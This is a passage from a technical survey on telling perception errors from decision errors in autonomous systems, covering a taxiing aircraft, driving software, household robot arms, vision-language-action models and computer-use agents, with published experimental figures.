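The answer also depends on how the engineers drew up the contract. DaRePC fits the contract to what perception can do and excludes the conditions in which perception does badly. If an aircraft left its approach path in the sun's glare, the first row of the table would apply, and the fault would lie with whoever allowed a landing in those conditions. Hsieh and colleagues instead set the allowed error by how much the controller can tolerate. If such a contract also covered glare, the same event would count as a perception failure. In both cases the camera software failed to find the runway, and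 an engineer who wanted the aircraft to land in glare would have to improve that software or add another sensor.

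## Modelled perception errors in a taxiing aircraft and a driving system

A perception contract shows that a system is safe while every estimate stays within the contract. It doesn't give the probability of failure when some estimates fall outside it, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. To get that probability, engineers can measure how often perception makes each mistake, then replace the camera and network with a simple model that makes the same mistakes at the same rates. They leave the controller g and the vehicle's motion f unchanged. This reverses the usual substitution test, because engineers add errors to a working system to see which ones make it fail.

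### From a confusion table to a risk of leaving the taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. They divided position into five ranges and heading into three, then compared TaxiNet's estimates with the true values for 11,108 images. The results for heading form a *confusion matrix*:

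| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each row gives the probabilities of the three estimates for one true heading. A second matrix does the same for position, and the model treats the two kinds of error as independent. The matrices, the controller and the aircraft's motion together give a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The program PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure.

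Suppose the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead. With perfect perception, the controller would always go straight. But TaxiNet classifies a centred aircraft as centred 84.2 percent of the time, as right of centre 14.8 percent and as left of centre 1 percent. Combined with the first row of the table, these figures imply that the controller goes straight 61 percent of the time, turns right 27 percent and turns left 12 percent.

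The most likely way for the aircraft to leave the taxiway starts with a needless right turn (27 percent). The aircraft then goes straight when it should turn back (20 percent), and does so again at the next step (17 percent). Multiplying the unrounded probabilities gives a risk of about 0.9 percent within three decisions. Almost none of the risk is of leaving on the left, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably than a right one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

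The published figures also allow a substitution test, in which the model gets the true value for one of TaxiNet's two estimates. With the true position and TaxiNet's heading errors, the three-step risk falls to about 0.35 percent. With the true heading and TaxiNet's position errors, it falls to zero, however long the aircraft taxis. Repairing the heading estimate first would therefore reduce the risk more than starting with position.

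That zero depends on the absence of certain mistakes from the data, such as TaxiNet reading an aircraft far to the left as being on the right. TaxiNet made this mistake on none of 398 images, which is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.75 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk of failure, but only for up to four steps, because the calculation became too slow. To get that far, they left out every mistake with a count of zero. Including those mistakes made little difference in the one shorter case where they could check.

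The same figures show that accuracy can be misleading. The table below compares how often TaxiNet's estimate falls in exactly the right ranges with how often it leads to the right command.

| True state of the aircraft | Estimate correct | Command correct |
|---|---|---|
| centred, pointing straight | 57% | 61% |
| left of centre, pointing left | 35% | 97% |
| right of centre, pointing right | 34% | 76% |

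TaxiNet's estimates are most accurate when the aircraft is centred and straight, but that is also where they most often lead to wrong commands. An aircraft that has drifted left needs to turn right, and many wrong estimates still produce a right turn. The last column is a simple planner-aware measure, which scores perception by the decisions it leads to. It leaves out how serious each wrong decision is, and a needless turn in the middle of the taxiway is easier to correct than a missed turn near the edge.

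### Errors that persist

The model draws an error at each step independently of earlier steps. The effect of this assumption is clearest in a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested, which checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with errors on earlier images. About 82 percent of images pass the check, and TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 76 percent of those, compared with 70 percent of all images. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, that would happen about once in 30 million attempts, but glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

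Watson and colleagues addressed part of this problem by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. In the dark images, it classified a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left more often (621 images) than correctly (499). The researchers then calculated the risk over two 20-step periods for an aircraft with at least a 90 percent chance of starting centred and straight.

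| Light in the two periods | Worst-case risk of straying too far |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| one model for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled model in the last row behaves as if the light could change at random with every image. Its risk estimate is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the actual risk in the dark. An engineer who had only the pooled figure might redesign the controller, even though the separate figures suggest that the problem is perception in poor light.

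Errors can still repeat under the same lighting conditions. In the confusion matrix, TaxiNet classifies a right heading as left 10.7 percent of the time, so two such errors in a row should occur 1.1 percent of the time if they are independent. If a shadow on the taxiway made the second error 80 percent likely after the first, two in a row would occur 8.6 percent of the time.

The answer also depends on how coarsely the model divides up the world. Peper and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering towards a target and changed only the size of the model's grid squares. Halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6 percent to 99.98 percent. A low figure from such a model may therefore reflect a coarse grid rather than a fault in perception or control.

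Like a learned contract, a confusion matrix leaves out errors from conditions that nobody sampled, such as snow on the taxiway. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises Watson and colleagues' method for lacking guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces error rates with limits on the errors. Conformal prediction uses the errors on known examples to set a limit that new errors should rarely exceed, and here the limit varies with the state of the vehicle. The method then computes everywhere the vehicle could go if its errors stay within the limits. This accounts for the uncertainty from having few examples, but standard conformal prediction still assumes that new examples resemble the old ones.

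### Deriving the requirement from the controller

Any record of past mistakes is incomplete, so engineers can instead assume that perception could make any mistake and work out which ones matter. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, without using the network or any images.

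They first tested the controller with perfect perception, where any failure would be the controller's fault, and found none. They then let the estimate take any value at every step, and their software traced each failure back to the estimates that led to it. Removing those estimates leaves the *weakest assumption*, the largest set of estimate sequences that keeps the aircraft safe. A network is safe with this controller if and only if it always satisfies this assumption.

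For example, in the coarsest version, with three ranges each for position and heading, TaxiNet can return nine different estimates. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the centre line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right, only three of these are allowed, and all three make the controller turn left.

This requirement can allow a large error and forbid a much smaller one. If the aircraft is 7.9 m to the right and pointing 34 degrees right, the assumption allows an estimate of 0 m and 12 degrees, because the controller still turns left. If the aircraft is 3 m to the right and pointing 12 degrees right, the assumption forbids an estimate of 2.6 m and 11 degrees, because the controller would go straight. This contrast arises partly because the grid is coarse and treats 3 m and 7.9 m as the same position. Păsăreanu and colleagues showed that finer grids are practical. With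 303 possible estimates, their software took 82 seconds to derive the assumption.

They also turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates that assumption. The monitor can't access the aircraft's true position during the run, so it starts from a known position and calculates where each command should have taken the aircraft. The safety guarantee therefore holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts, without wind or a slippery surface. Another drawback is that, with TaxiNet's measured error rates, the chance that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 100 percent as the run got longer. A more accurate version of the network only delayed this.

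### Modelled errors in driving

A driving system's perception software has to output a changing list of objects, not just two numbers. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni and colleagues bypassed the perception software in Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. A simulator supplied the true list of objects, and their error model altered it before passing it to the decision-making software.

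In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the error model sometimes removed that vehicle from the list of detected objects. The experiment varied the share of time the vehicle was missing and the average length of the gaps. Driving got safer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75 percent, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps mattered far more, and the car could often avoid a collision despite frequent gaps if each one was short.

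The other scenario involved a pedestrian. When the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, the system failed even with the true object list, so the fault lay in its decisions. When the pedestrian walked across, position errors had little effect on safety. Piazzoni and colleagues then let the car detect the pedestrian perfectly in every frame but made it lose track at random and treat the same person as a new object. As the chance of losing track approached 50 percent, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict a crossing and did not brake. The software in the Tempe crash had a similar weakness.

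Frequent, brief interruptions were therefore fairly harmless when following a car but dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing. The car in front is already in the lane, so the system only needs to see it, but avoiding the pedestrian requires predicting their movement. A single perception score can capture this difference only if it takes the situation into account. Piazzoni and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary, and they wrote the error models by hand instead of fitting them to a real detector.

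### Crashes with high accuracy scores

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for the most accurate perception that would still make a car crash. They measured accuracy with the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure with a maximum of 1 that combines missed and false detections with errors in position, size and other properties.

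The search began by hiding one vehicle from the planner for an entire simulated drive. If this caused a collision, the search shortened the disappearance to roughly the briefest that still caused one. It then made random changes, restoring some detections and adding small errors in position and angle. It kept a change if the score rose and the car still crashed.

During a left turn across traffic, the search reduced missed detections from 48 to one, and the car still crashed. The other 389 detections were off by an average of 6 cm and about 2 degrees, and this perception scored 0.98. Following a vehicle in the same lane was harder to disrupt. The highest-scoring crash in that scenario scored 0.81 and included 148 missed detections.

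| Perception error | Detection accuracy | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|
| car ahead missing from a quarter of frames, in short gaps | poor | about as safe as with more frequent detection |
| random errors in a pedestrian's position | reduced | little change |
| pedestrian detected in every frame, but track often lost | perfect | car does not brake |
| one missed detection and 6 cm average position error | 0.98 out of 1 | collision during a left turn |

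The first three rows come from Piazzoni and colleagues' system and the last from Sadeghi and colleagues', so the effects are not directly comparable. But within each row, accuracy poorly predicts what the car does.

Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a score that penalises the longest unbroken run of missed detections, which is a step towards a planner-aware measure. The search avoided this penalty too, by replacing missed detections with small shifts in position. Some of these shifts built up in the tracking software, which combines successive detections to work out where a vehicle is going.

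It is unclear how often such errors would occur on a real road. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples from a model of a real detector's errors. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The crash-causing errors were fairly plausible under the same model. But small random changes to them usually prevented the crash, so each crash seems to need a precise combination of errors. Sadeghi and colleagues write that they can't calculate the total probability of all such combinations, so they can't show that it is small enough to ignore.

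Fault in these crashes is hard to assign for the same reason as in the braking example. Correcting the detections prevents the crash, which suggests a perception error. But most of the errors Sadeghi and colleagues found scored better than 99 percent of the modelled detector's results, so a planner cannot depend on getting better detections than these. They recommend using the errors to find weaknesses in the planner.

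Both driving studies depend on a list of objects that the tester can alter. End-to-end networks have no such list, and Sadeghi and colleagues exclude them from their method. A tester could alter the camera images instead, but could not tell from a crash whether the network misread the scene or read it correctly and chose badly.

### Finding the faulty module on the road

All these methods need the true state of the world, which a car on the road doesn't have. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, look for disagreements between modules instead. Their *diagnostic graph* links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it.

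Suppose a lidar, a camera and a radar cover the same stretch of road, and a monitor tests whether each pair agrees. If only the camera misses a pedestrian, it disagrees with the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. The simplest explanation is a single fault in the camera. But if the lidar and the radar both miss the pedestrian, the test results are the same, so the monitor wrongly identifies the camera as faulty.

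Antonante and colleagues give conditions under which a monitor is certain to identify every fault. The conditions apply to tests that compare two outputs and always fail when exactly one is wrong. With N possible faults, the guarantee covers at most (N − 1)/2 faults at once, and no more than the number of tests that involve any one fault. If there are three sensors and each has one possible fault, the monitor can identify one fault. It would need at least five such sensors to identify two with certainty.

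Real tests also miss faults and raise false alarms, so Antonante and colleagues developed a probabilistic version. The probability that a test passes is the product of one factor for each fault it covers. That factor is 1 minus the chance of catching the fault if the fault is present, and 1 minus the chance of a false alarm if it is absent. With a 90 percent chance of catching a fault and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a test that compares two sensors passes about 90 percent of the time when both work, 9.5 percent when one is faulty and 1 percent when both are. The 1 percent figure makes sense if the sensors fail in different ways, but if both miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test passes.

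They tried several versions on Apollo 7 in ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. The system had a lidar, a camera, a radar and a module that fused their results. Eighteen tests compared the four outputs in pairs for missed or phantom objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a given fault was present.

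| Method | Faults in outputs | Faults in modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| probabilistic diagnostic graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% |
| blame the less reliable module in each failed test | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| blame both modules in each failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% |

The graph was best overall, but a fixed ranking of the modules by reliability was slightly better at identifying the faulty module. Combining tests from two successive moments gave the graph a lead of about one percentage point on that task as well. Antonante and colleagues note that identifying bad outputs is more useful for preventing an accident, while identifying bad modules is more useful to designers and regulators.

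The experiment counted a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong, so the module figures don't quite measure which module caused an error. If the camera and lidar both missed a pedestrian and the fusion module passed on what it received, the fusion module would count as faulty too. To find out whether it had made a mistake of its own, an engineer would still need to run a substitution test, in which the fusion module is given correct inputs.

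The monitor may also do worse in unfamiliar situations. Antonante and colleagues took a sample every 0.3 seconds and divided the samples at random between training and testing, so some test samples came from almost the same moment as a training sample. Even with this overlap, the graph misjudged about one of the 16 possible faults per test sample. Applied to the 165 test samples at 95 percent confidence, their formula puts the upper limit on the expected number of mistakes at nearly three per sample. The formula assumes that samples are independent, but samples taken 0.3 seconds apart are not.

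The 18 tests cover only perception. If a car hits something after every test has passed, the results can't show whether the planner chose badly or the sensors all made the same mistake.

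## Robot arms that fail at household tasks

Suppose a robot arm has to boil water. It fills a pot, puts it on the fourth burner of the stove and turns on the second. A video would show the mistake, but several faults could have caused it.

| Candidate fault | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| object not seen | the robot never detected the fourth burner's knob | its list of detected objects |
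| state misjudged | it recorded the pot as standing on the second burner | its estimate of the pot's position |
| plan wrong | the plan named the second burner | the plan |
| movement failed | it reached for the right knob and slipped | motor commands compared with the arm's movement |
| task impossible | the fourth burner's knob is missing | no other robot can do the task either |

A robot arm makes a perception error when it misses an object or misjudges a state. A wrong plan is a decision error, unless it followed from a false estimate. A slip is a fault in the arm's movement, and a failure caused by a missing knob is not the robot's fault.

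### Comparing the outcome with the plan

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, use this burner mix-up as an example. Their method turns the robot's recordings into text and asks a language model, GPT-4, what went wrong. The text has three layers:

1. *Sensor summary*: for each moment, the relevant objects, their states (such as "turned on"), their positions relative to each other, and any recognisable sound.
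2. *Event summary*: captions for the moments when something changed, a sound started or stopped, or the robot finished a step.
3. *Subgoal summary*: only what the sensors picked up at the end of each step in the plan.

The language model starts with the subgoal summary and checks whether each step achieved its purpose. If a step did not, the method treats the case as an execution failure, and the model reads the earlier event captions to find the cause. In another version of the task, the robot reached the stove with an empty gripper at 44 seconds. The captions recorded the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so the model concluded that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

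If every step succeeded but the task failed, the method treats the failure as a planning error, and the model compares the plan with the final state. In the burner case, the model detected the mismatch and generated a correction, which was to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth.

This division between execution and planning differs from the one between perception and decision. The original plan had the robot put the pot on a "stove burner" and turn on a "stove burner", without specifying which. Some part of the system had to match those words to particular burners, a step engineers call *grounding*, and it chose two different ones. It may have lost track of the pot's location, or it may have had the location but failed to use it when choosing a burner. The correction works in either case, so we can't infer the cause from its success.

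Liu and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a set of 130 staged failures. They produced 100 in a simulated kitchen and 30 in a toy kitchen, where a person steered a real arm by remote control. The published percentages imply the group sizes below.

| | Simulated, execution (43) | Simulated, planning (57) | Real, execution (16) | Real, planning (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct explanation | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
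| correct time of failure | 96.0% | 80.7% | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| task completed after correction | 79.1% | 80.7% | not reported | not reported |

Without an explanation to guide the correction, the robot recovered from only 41.9 percent of the simulated execution failures and 56.1 percent of the planning failures. The explanations therefore contained useful information, even when they did not identify the underlying fault.

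In simulation, the method received the true objects and states. In the real kitchen, it relied on detectors, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to perception errors. The drop for execution failures was about three cases out of 16, and the tasks also differed between the two settings. A better test kept the same 16 failures and language model but took the descriptions from a general image-captioning program. The number of correct explanations fell from 11 to one. Removing only the sound reduced it from 11 to eight.

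The explainer can therefore make perception errors of its own and report failures that didn't happen. For example, if its detector misses a pot in the gripper, it may report that the robot dropped the pot. Using the robot's cameras and detectors makes this worse, because the explainer may then repeat the mistake it is supposed to find.

### Training models to recognise failures

Later researchers trained models specifically for this job. For *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) took successful demonstrations in a simulator and altered them to fail in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, loosening its grip mid-movement, shifting its target or swapping the order of two actions. They used the resulting 49,000 image-question pairs to train a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). For each step, the model judges whether the robot succeeded and, if not,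 explains why.

On real failures adapted from RoboFail, the larger version of AHA judged success correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for GPT-4o with five worked examples. Three robot systems succeeded an average of 21.4 percentage points more often with AHA's feedback than with GPT-4 models. The gains ranged from 5 to 37 points.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) checks plans and movements separately. Before the robot moves, the model compares the plan with the instruction and a picture of the scene. After each step, it compares pictures from before and after. Its roughly 31,000 training examples include real recordings. The researchers turned some of these recordings into failures by keeping the pictures and changing the instruction.

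On RoboFail, Guardian correctly judged 86 percent of executions and 70 percent of plans, compared with 80 and 67 percent for GPT-4o. The test included only 30 plans, so the planning scores differ by one plan. GPT-4o had scored 55 percent on Duan and colleagues' version of the test when given no examples, which suggests that scores depend heavily on how researchers present the images and the question.

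Pacaud and colleagues also let the checker trigger up to three new attempts on a real arm. The table shows the combined results for their three tasks. In half the runs, a person interfered by moving or swapping objects.

| Checker | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| same base model, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

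The untrained checker helped when someone interfered, but it made the robot perform worse when undisturbed because it was poor at telling success from failure. Guardian also made mistakes, in one case judging a grasp successful although the gripper had missed the plate.

A deeper limitation of using spoiled demonstrations to locate faults is that different faults can produce the same movement. Duan and colleagues know which change they made, but their model learns to recognise the resulting movement. A gripper might close 3 cm beside a mug because a researcher shifted its target or because of an error in the camera's estimate of the mug's position, and the two failures would look the same. *WorldFailBench* (2026) also separates planning from execution, but its annotation rules state that the labels describe visible behaviour and do not establish its cause inside the robot's software.

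### Models that produce no plan

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps images and an instruction directly to arm movements. Like an end-to-end driving network, it produces no intermediate estimate that researchers can inspect or replace, but they can still change its inputs one at a time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors separately in a standard set of simulated tasks. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and its layout changes include both moved targets and extra objects. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier VLA, with the newer systems in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) on every factor except sensor noise.

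| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| lighting | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| background | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| object layout | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

All three systems cope well with new backgrounds and lighting but fail much more often when the camera is moved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* improved results by expressing movements in coordinates that depend on the current view, instead of coordinates fixed to the room. The largest gains came with moved cameras and new starting poses. A model may therefore find the mug in the image but fail to convert its position into the right movement, so these failures aren't necessarily perception errors.

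A viewpoint test can also mislead if the robot has a second camera on its wrist, because the robot can succeed by relying on the view that did not change. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids this by blocking the wrist camera's images during training and testing.

Another approach is to split the system back into separate parts. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets the instruction, and the part that controls the arm never receives the original wording. If a rephrased instruction causes a failure, engineers know to examine the planner first. Moving the camera still cut the arm's success rate by 79 percentage points, to 9.8 percent.

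A robot arm that reaches for the wrong object may have misidentified it or ignored the instruction. Keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object can help a tester tell which happened. For example, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reports that π0.5, a widely tested VLA, twice mistook an eggplant for a grape. If the arm still reached for the eggplant when asked for something else, the instruction probably had little influence.

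Published failure counts depend heavily on how researchers classify each failure. *APT* (2026) attributes all 20 of π0.5's failures in a chain of tasks to language: 12 involved the wrong subtask or a switch at the wrong time, and 8 involved the wrong target. By contrast, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes 6 percent of 180 failures to language, 9 percent to perception, and about 75 percent to task-level categories such as grasping. The two studies used different tasks and models, but they also used different failure categories. A missed grasp counts as a task-level failure even though a misjudged depth could have caused it.

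Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Pacaud and colleagues describe SAFE, a 2025 detector that uses a VLA's internal representations to predict failure. It learned from the final outcome of each run, so it can warn of a failure but not identify the cause. To test perception, a researcher would need to find where the model represents a particular fact, such as which burner the pot is on, then alter that representation and see whether the arm moves differently.

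Agents that describe what they see are easier to check. *HumanCLAW* (2026) has vision-language models steer a simulated body and compares how often the target came into view with how often the model acknowledged it. For the strongest models, the two rates differed by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Most failures to find the target came from poor decisions about where to look, which kept the target out of view. Naming an object correctly is still weak evidence that the model has located it correctly. *VLAN* (2026) points out in its analysis of navigation that a model can identify an obstacle and misjudge its position.

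### Memory, movement and the combination

In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate abilities by varying what simulated tasks require. Ten tasks require memory and reasoning but only simple movements, ten give explicit instructions but require precise or timely movements, and ten require both kinds of ability. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through a motion planner, succeeded in 52.7 percent of attempts at the memory and reasoning tasks, 39.0 percent at the movement tasks and 12.0 percent at the combined tasks.

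They also ran the same tasks with different clutter, materials and lighting. Four VLAs kept 86 to 94 percent of their successes on the movement tasks but only 28 to 41 percent on the memory tasks. The models could still find a target in view but could not use what they had seen earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models remember how scenes looked in training rather than what the scenes contained. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the memory tasks fell only from 54.7 to 50.7 percent.

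For each failed run of three systems, the researchers then looked for the first error that the robot could not recover from. Fixed rules settled 22 to 38 percent of cases. A language model classified the rest, and people reviewed the cases it marked as uncertain.

| System | Failures attributed to movement |
|---|---|
| G0.5 (a VLA) | 41.4% |
| InternW0 (which also predicts how the scene will change) | 37.2% |
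| GPT-6 Astra | 55.3% |

The main categories group perception and reasoning errors together, but more detailed labels sometimes separate them. In a task to press whichever button was lit, G0.5 failed 190 times. It misread the light in 90 cases, failed to change its response after the light changed in 88, and pressed badly or at the wrong time in eight. The 88 cases are ambiguous because the model may have missed the change, or detected it and still not changed its response.

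A single label also hides how one fault leads to another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) allows several labels for the same run. In one of its examples, a gripper drops a block at random and the agent does not look again. The hardware fault then produces a false estimate, which leads to more failed actions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different tasks provides limited evidence about causes. They plan substitution tests that give each system the correct task state in one experiment and scripted movements in another. Any failures that remained with both substitutions in place would come from combining the two abilities.

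### Ruling out an impossible task

Before looking for a fault in the robot, an investigator should check that the task was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that automates this check. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, then gives each one to both the agent and an independent search program, which tries sequences of actions in the simulator until it reaches the goal or stops. If the search program succeeds where the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the search program finds no solution, AIProbe classes the task as unsolvable.

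AIProbe resembles a substitution test that replaces the whole agent at once. Mehta and colleagues tried it on games and control problems, not on robot arms. In one game, an agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava. On average, about 6,800 of 10,000 generated lava tasks had no solution, and the original agent solved all the others. Without AIProbe, a developer might have blamed the agent for those failures.

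The researchers also deliberately introduced defects. In one version of the agent, they removed lava from its representation of the world, which is a perception error in the broad sense. In another, they removed the penalty for entering lava, so the agent had no reason to avoid it. The table gives the average number of failures on solvable tasks.

| Problem | Original agent | Missing information | Faulty reward | Both defects |
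|---|---|---|---|---|
| lava grid | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| three agents sharing a space | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |

In the lava grid, an agent unaware of the lava and an agent indifferent to it failed equally often, so counting failures can't show whether an agent is wrong about its surroundings or has the wrong goal. Mehta and colleagues deliberately leave that question to later, more detailed diagnosis. The aircraft results also show that a defective agent can fail less often than the original.

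Finding a solution proves that a task is possible, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, especially when the search has a time limit. In the game Flappy Bird, only about 2,300 of the 10,000 generated tasks are classified as either solvable or unsolvable. The search program also receives the true result of every action it tries. It may therefore solve a task that a robot's cameras don't provide enough information to solve, in which case fixing the "agent error" may require another sensor.

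*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a related method in which each test comes with a reference solution, so researchers know beforehand that the task is possible. When an agent fails, the next step is to propose a cause and the condition that triggers it, then build a similar test to see whether the error recurs.

### Classing faults by what the robot can do

A robot can sometimes recover without knowing which component failed. It can pick up a pot it dropped or switch burners if it lit the wrong one, but if a knob is missing, it has to ask for help. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz propose a taxonomy to support this kind of recovery, arguing that earlier taxonomies covered too little of what the robot itself could do about a fault.

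They based it on reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater research vehicle. In 192 dives, something departed from the plan, but only 24 ended in an aborted mission. The taxonomy describes each fault in three ways:

- *Cause*: hardware, software, the environment or human error.
- *Condition*: the circumstances in which the fault occurs, whether it is constant or intermittent, and whether those circumstances cause it or merely coincide with it.
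- *Effect*: the mission ends, the behaviour departs from the plan, or the system deteriorates without any visible change in behaviour yet.

On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on the outside of Sentry created uneven drag, and the vehicle drifted off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 m/s. The operators decided to limit its speed on later dives. A robot that had recorded the condition and the effect could limit its own speed without knowing whether its position estimate or its steering was at fault.

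This works for faults the robot can avoid or undo. A kitchen robot that keeps misjudging which burner holds the pot will go on making corrections until someone repairs its perception. The taxonomy helps less with that repair, because misreading sensor data and choosing a bad action can both count as software failures.

The dive reports also contain too little information to establish the causes of many faults. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the faults into categories and agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the rest by hand. They write that establishing a cause generally requires access to the system while it is running. For example, a sensor that always fails partway through a dive may be flooding at depth, or someone may have set it to switch off after a certain time.

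## Computer-use agents that misread the screen

A computer-use agent is a vision-language model that operates software through the screen, as a person would. At each step it receives a screenshot, sometimes with the page's underlying code, and returns an action, such as a click at specific coordinates, text to type or a key press. The computer carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished.

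A program can save every screenshot and action exactly, so an investigator has a much better record than Sentry's dive reports did. But the record doesn't include the agent's estimate of what was on the screen unless the agent wrote it down before acting.

Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight on a travel site, which costs $312. It could fail in at least four ways.

| Failure | Example |
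|---|---|
| misreads the screen | it reads $312 as $372 and picks another flight |
| chooses a bad plan | it sorts by departure time and takes the first flight |
| clicks the wrong place | it means to select the $312 flight but clicks the button one row down |
| doesn't notice that an action had no effect | it clicks before the page has loaded, then carries on as if it had selected a flight |

The third failure also fits the first class. Suppose the right button is 440 pixels from the top of the screen, and the agent writes "select the $312 flight" but clicks at 480. Most researchers would call this a grounding error because the agent planned the right action but clicked in the wrong place. But if the model had located the button at 480, the click was correct for its false estimate of the screen. Piazzoni and colleagues' list of perception errors in driving includes an object in the wrong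 position, and a mislocated button is the same kind of error. If the model had located the button correctly and then produced the wrong number, the error arose in carrying out the action.

An investigator could show the model the same screenshot and ask only where the $312 button is. An answer near 480 would suggest a perception error, while an answer near 440 would suggest a fault in producing the click. This is weak evidence, because a model may process an image differently when asked a different question.

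### Letting people do the clicking

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) ran an early substitution test on grounding in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. At each step, their agent, SeeAct, first used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe the next action in words from a screenshot, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. SeeAct then grounded that description by matching it to an element in the page's code.

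They tried three automatic ways to do the matching. In one, the model described the element's text and type, and a program searched the page for it. In another, the model chose from a written list of candidate elements. In the third, it chose from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. For the substitution, people read the model's description and picked the element it described. The table shows the percentage of correct steps on saved web pages, with 30 tasks in each column.

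| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| search by text and type | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| written list of candidates | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| people | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

On live websites, the agent completed 46 of 90 tasks (51.1 percent) when people did the grounding and 34 (37.8 percent) with the written list, the best automatic method. Correct grounding removed a net 12 of the 56 failures, or about a fifth. The other 44 tasks failed even though a person had picked the intended element at every step, so something else caused those failures, such as a misread page or a bad plan. The test can't separate those two causes because GPT-4V read the page and planned the action in a single step. It may also slightly overstate the effect of grounding, since a person can interpret a vague description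 that a program could not.

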